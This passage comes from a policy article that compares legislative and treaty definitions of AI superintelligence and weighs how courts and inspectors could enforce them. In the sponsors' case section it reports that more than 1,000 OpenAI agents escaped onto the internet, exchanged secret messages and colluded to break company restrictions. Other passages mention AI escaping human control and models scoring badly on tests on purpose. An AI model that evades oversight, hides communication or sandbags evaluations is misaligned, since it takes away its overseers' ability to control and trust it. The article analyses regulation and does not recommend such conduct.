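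Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are reckless if they know about a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Every developer of a large model knows that unexpected abilities may appear, and Pachocki accepts that nobody can say beforehand which ones. A developer that trained a bigger model in good faith could therefore build something illegal, and prosecutors could argue that it had known the risk.

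The sponsors might accept the bill's effect on current models. Casar said that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities" besides superintelligence, including the ability to develop biochemical weapons or new AI. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, which suggests that developers could keep a model if they removed the dangerous part. Hacking ability would be hard to remove, because repairing a security flaw requires the ability to find it. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but a model good enough at biology to design new medicines may also help with weapons.

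If the sponsors want to halt models like GPT-6.2 Astra, the bill's title is misleading. Members of Congress may think they are voting on a hypothetical machine, even though the precursor clause would apply to products their constituents use at work.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar rely mainly on evidence that companies are losing control of the AI they already have. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work that became too dangerous, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful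 steps to keep them.

Casar objects to voluntary limits on the grounds that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

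The incidents are good evidence for regulating how companies contain their agents. They are weaker evidence for a threshold based on breadth of ability, because the agents escaped without matching people in most domains. A containment rule would have covered these agents whatever their scores in other areas.

Even some people who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

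### A definition that guides a report

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had already put a breadth test in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes their idea of superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. CongressDocket's summary of the bill uses the phrase "superhuman cognitive performance", so the confusion between matching and exceeding human ability is not limited to Sanders and Casar.

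This definition joins its conditions with "and", where Sanders and Casar use "or", which makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. If evaluators detect each of the three features 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will detect all three in only 73% of the systems that have them.

The mistake would have milder consequences in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, though, which does not ban systems that meet the definition. The bill requires the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing program. Officials would use the definition to study how close such systems were to superintelligence, and a vague definition does little harm in research because nobody goes to prison for building a system that meets it. Under the text reproduced on Congress.wiki, officials would also propose ways for the government to respond, including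 nationalization.

### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts in force. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not set human ability as the standard. As a rough guide, an explanatory passage in the Act says a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data.

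Most of these models face only modest duties, such as documentation. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category based on high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is therefore compared with other models rather than with people. This makes the test easier to apply, because benchmarks already compare models with one another. But the test would classify as many models as high-impact in a year when the best ones were harmless as in a year when they could overthrow a government.

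Regulators can start with training compute instead of that comparison. They presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which settles most cases quickly. The developer can present evidence that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold based on expert advice or other evidence.

Sanders and Casar use the same number to trigger a pause. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023. In Europe, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the American bill, the developer would have to stop until the new department had finished its rules. The number is a reasonable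 basis for extra duties but a crude one for a halt, since it would stop a company from building a safer version of a three-year-old model.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre would make the rules stricter as a system combines more of the three properties discussed earlier: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
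| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the government | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approves a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees limits on harm, and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Above a limit on computing power | Banned | Banned |

Tier 4 would ban systems that exceed 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations per second when running, until countries agreed to raise the limit. Only this tier depends on a number, while the lower tiers depend on judgments about ability. If one of those judgments were wrong, the developer would face an audit or a delay rather than a ban.

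The word "strong" still needs a definition for each property. The tiers would put a specialized model for designing pathogens in tier 1, so its treatment would depend entirely on how officials assessed its use. Since developers can often add autonomy with software, an AI expert adviser in tier 2 could move to tier 3 after its audit. Aguirre's scheme would be better if it included the phrase about easy modification from the Sanders and Casar summary and clearly defined "easily".

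### A British bill about power

ControlAI drafted the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced on September 8, 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not require ability across many domains. Supporters argued for the bill in Parliament on national security grounds, and the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech that compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

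This is close to the American power test and has the same problem of proof. It might also cover narrow systems. A hacking program that could shut down police computers would make human authorities ineffective and could do serious damage, but few people would call it a superintelligence. Covering it may be acceptable in a national security law, because the government would want to stop the program anyway.

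The British bill also uses "precursor" to mean resources and inputs that could contribute to building superintelligence, which the government would monitor and restrict. Inspectors can count chips before training starts, but they can look for a capacity to deceive only once a model exists. Developers can learn the law's purpose from the definition, but day-to-day enforcement would rely mostly on the controls on inputs.

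Sobel introduced the text as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law unless the government supports it.

### A treaty that counts computation

International rules have to work for inspectors from rival countries who may not share their tests or trust each other's experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a researchers' proposal with a full example text, therefore limits computing power. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4, and monitor those above 10^22.

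This rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model matches people, but it forbids a great many harmless models. The proposal concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It argues that racing toward superintelligence would be worse.

A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Patel and Han measured the gains from better data and better designs in small models, and these multiply to a factor of about 44 between 2019 and 2025. If large models gained as much, a developer in 2025 could do with 10^24 operations roughly what took 4 × 10^25 in 2019. The draft would also restrict some AI research. That should slow the weakening, but research would be much harder to inspect than a data center.

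The table gives the position of each text, with the latest status that its sources report.

| Text | What crosses the line | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Breadth, power over humanity or any one precursor | Ban | In committee in both houses, November 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | More than 10^26 training operations | Federal testing | Introduced September 2025; no floor debate by June 2026 |
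| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Extra duties | Law; duties began in August 2025 |
| Aguirre's tiers | Combinations of three properties, then a computing limit | Stricter rules, then a ban | Proposal |
| UK bill | Ability to defeat human authorities | Ban | Private member's bill, introduced September 2026 |
| Draft treaty | More than 10^24 training operations | Ban | Proposal |

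### What a court or an inspector can apply

The definitions that match the danger most closely are the hardest to apply. An inspector can check a count of operations against a company's records, but the count does not show what the model can do. The power to disempower humanity is what people fear, but no laboratory can measure it. A breadth threshold falls between the two, since evaluators can test whether a model meets it once somebody has specified the domains and the human standard.

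American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Landes says the bill still needs, among other things, a definition that could survive constitutional scrutiny. According to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries take an expert to interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. His comparison with other laws works well for licensing, where a drug company asks a regulator whether its product is safe enough and waits for an answer. It works less well for a crime, because the experts would give their opinion at the trial, after the company had acted.

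Any ban on development also has a timing problem, because evaluators can test a system's abilities only after training, when the developer has already built what the law forbids. A rule that applies before training has to rely on something else, such as the planned amount of computation, the loss of the previous model or the kinds of task in the training plan. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, so officials could object at both points. The bill's definition of superintelligence would still apply to a company that had done everything the department asked, unless the law made approval a defense.

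An expert panel could decide borderline cases and consider evidence that no benchmark covers. The bill would create an advisory board, which could serve as this panel if Congress gave its rulings legal force. But a panel can be slow, and its members may disagree or have worked for the companies they judge. A company also needs to know roughly what the panel will decide before spending a billion dollars on training.

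Published tests are more predictable. A regulator could list ten domains, choose a comparison group for each and set a passing score, which would turn "most domains" into something a court could apply. The tests would become outdated within a year or two, as benchmarks do, and developers would have a reason to make their models score badly. Congress is too slow to keep such a list current, so the regulator would need the power to change it. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's cautious approach, the Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress has to approve it.

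Combining these methods could offset the weaknesses of each. A count of operations could determine which developers have to file a plan, as in Europe. Published tests could then create a presumption that a system has crossed the threshold, and a panel could hear the developer's objections or add a system that the tests had missed. Criminal penalties could apply to people who hid a training run, faked a test result or ignored an order to stop. A jury can understand those acts, and nobody would go to prison for misjudging how a model compared with the average adult. The weakness of this arrangement is that a dangerous system could escape while the panel was still meeting, so the regulator would need the power to halt work during a review.

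Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could veto a new version. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would not need a breadth threshold, but its drafters would still have to define recursive self-improvement. Schlangen points out that the current bill uses the term once and never defines it.
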